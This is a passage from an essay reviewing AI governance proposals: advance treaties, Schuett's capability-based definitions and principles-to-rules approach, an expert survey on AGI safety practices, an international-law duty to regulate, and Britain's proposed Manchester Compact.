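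Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are pessimistic about getting that far. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, they write that geopolitical change and weak institutions make cooperation on AI appear "near impossible", and that real progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. They therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that governments could adopt them quickly. Aguirre also expects governments to change their minds only after intense campaigning or a serious AI disaster. Drafting a treaty in advance takes little effort, but it helps only if the crisis leaves governments time to act.

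### Regulating self-improvement instead

Jonas Schuett doubted that any definition of "AI" could meet the requirements for a legal definition, and he has similar doubts about AGI. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, he considers three ways to define which systems an AGI law covers. The law could refer to how developers build AGI, but nobody knows which method will work. It could refer to what people use AGI for, but a general system has no particular use. Or it could refer to how general the system's intelligence is, but he thinks that criterion is too vague.

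Schuett suggests regulating capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". A regulator could look for this capability without deciding whether a system matches human intelligence. GPT-4 lacked it because its abilities stayed fixed after training.

The definition is shorter than Aguirre's but not obviously easier to apply. It arguably covers a spam filter that learns from its users' corrections, since the filter repeatedly improves its own performance. But it might not cover the case that worries people most, a model that designs a more capable successor, because that model improves a different system. The British draft bill on superintelligence handles that case better because it refers to AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research with real autonomy.

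Schuett recognises that a single capability is rarely enough to define which systems a law should cover, and recommends combining several elements. For instance, lawmakers could regulate self-improvement only in general-purpose models trained with a lot of computing power. That would exclude the spam filter, but it would also make the law depend on computing power again, with the problems that brings.

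### Principles first, rules later

A less ambitious alternative is to leave the details open until regulators know more. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as an order to use a particular training method. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow their wording rather than their purpose. If a rule in 2023 had required every developer to train its models the way OpenAI trained GPT-4, it might have hindered the use of safer methods.

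Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, closely supervising how companies apply them, and quickly building expertise in government. Companies might submit a safety case before each release, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. As officials learned what worked, they would replace principles with rules. Some rules could be specific from the start, such as those setting out what developers must report about their models.

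This approach assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that companies are best placed to invent safety methods, and that officials can judge a company's precautions more easily than they can design them. It also assumes that companies' interests differ from the public's, which makes close supervision essential. Without it, companies could interpret a principle such as "safe and secure" however they wanted. If these assumptions are wrong, a stricter approach may be better. Schuett and his co-authors mention limits on computing power as one example.

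Aguirre disagrees with them mainly about how much time there is. Learning by experience works if the early mistakes are survivable, and he thinks a mistake with superintelligence would not be. For systems below his legal limits, though, the two plans are similar. Both rely on safety cases, and "controllability" in Aguirre's RT-3 is itself a broad principle that officials would have to interpret.

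Specialists already agreed on many precautions when GPT-4 was weeks old. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 51 of 92 invited experts rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with each statement. Agreement reached 98 percent for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by outsiders.

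Support was weaker for measures that would limit a company's freedom or involve its rivals. On a scale from −2 to 2, telling other AI companies about a powerful new model before releasing it averaged 0.4, and avoiding sudden jumps in capability averaged 0.6. Telling the government before release averaged 0.9, also among the five lowest scores. Employees of the AI companies agreed with the statements more than academics did, averaging 1.54 compared with 1.16.

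The researchers chose whom to invite, so the survey cannot show what AI experts in general believed. They also asked what companies should do, and it is easier to agree that companies should do something than to support a law that punishes them for not doing it. Still, the results suggest that a regulator in 2023 could have turned a few principles, such as outside testing, into rules fairly soon.

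### A duty to regulate under international law

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might threaten human existence. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle and human rights law. The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but generally accept that the risk is not zero. The three authors regard the principle as part of general international law, so that it binds states even without a treaty on AI. Human rights law requires states to protect people's lives as well as refrain from killing them.

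They find that existing rules do not fulfil this duty. For example, the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024, but the treaty does not specifically address extinction.

The argument depends heavily on the status of the precautionary principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal contours "remain debated". A government could also accept the duty and claim to have met it with a modest reporting law, because a general duty to reduce a risk does not require any particular measure, such as capping computing, licensing developers or banning AGI.

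Precaution can also count against strict rules, since people die when medical research is delayed. Aguirre acknowledges this harm but considers it smaller than the risk, because "almost everyone" will still enjoy the benefits if people wait until AGI is safe. That is a reasonable answer to the risk of extinction, but it doesn't help those who would die of a curable disease in the meantime. The legal argument is most useful to campaigners and opposition politicians, who can ask a government how it is meeting its obligations. It is unlikely to change the policy of a state that rejects those obligations.

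### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

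1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself, the capability that Schuett proposed to regulate. He warned that this might soon happen with little or no human involvement, and called it a "dangerous tipping point". He asked the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, to publish its advice to him. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful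 systems.

The four aims are principles in the sense of *From Principles to Rules*. They include no limit on computing power, no penalty and no threshold for when they apply, so it is unclear whether they would cover a model like GPT-4 or only something much stronger. The institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could fill some of the gaps. Incident reporting would be the easiest aim to turn into a rule, since California and New York have already passed laws requiring it. "AI does what we want" would be the hardest, because nobody has a reliable test for it.

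Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on this but needs the United States and China to take part. Both belong to the G20, so Burnham could raise the issue with them there, which he could not do in a purely Western group. But G20 declarations do not bind members, and President Trump has denounced global schemes to control AI. Any delay would also hold up a dedicated AI law in Britain. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.
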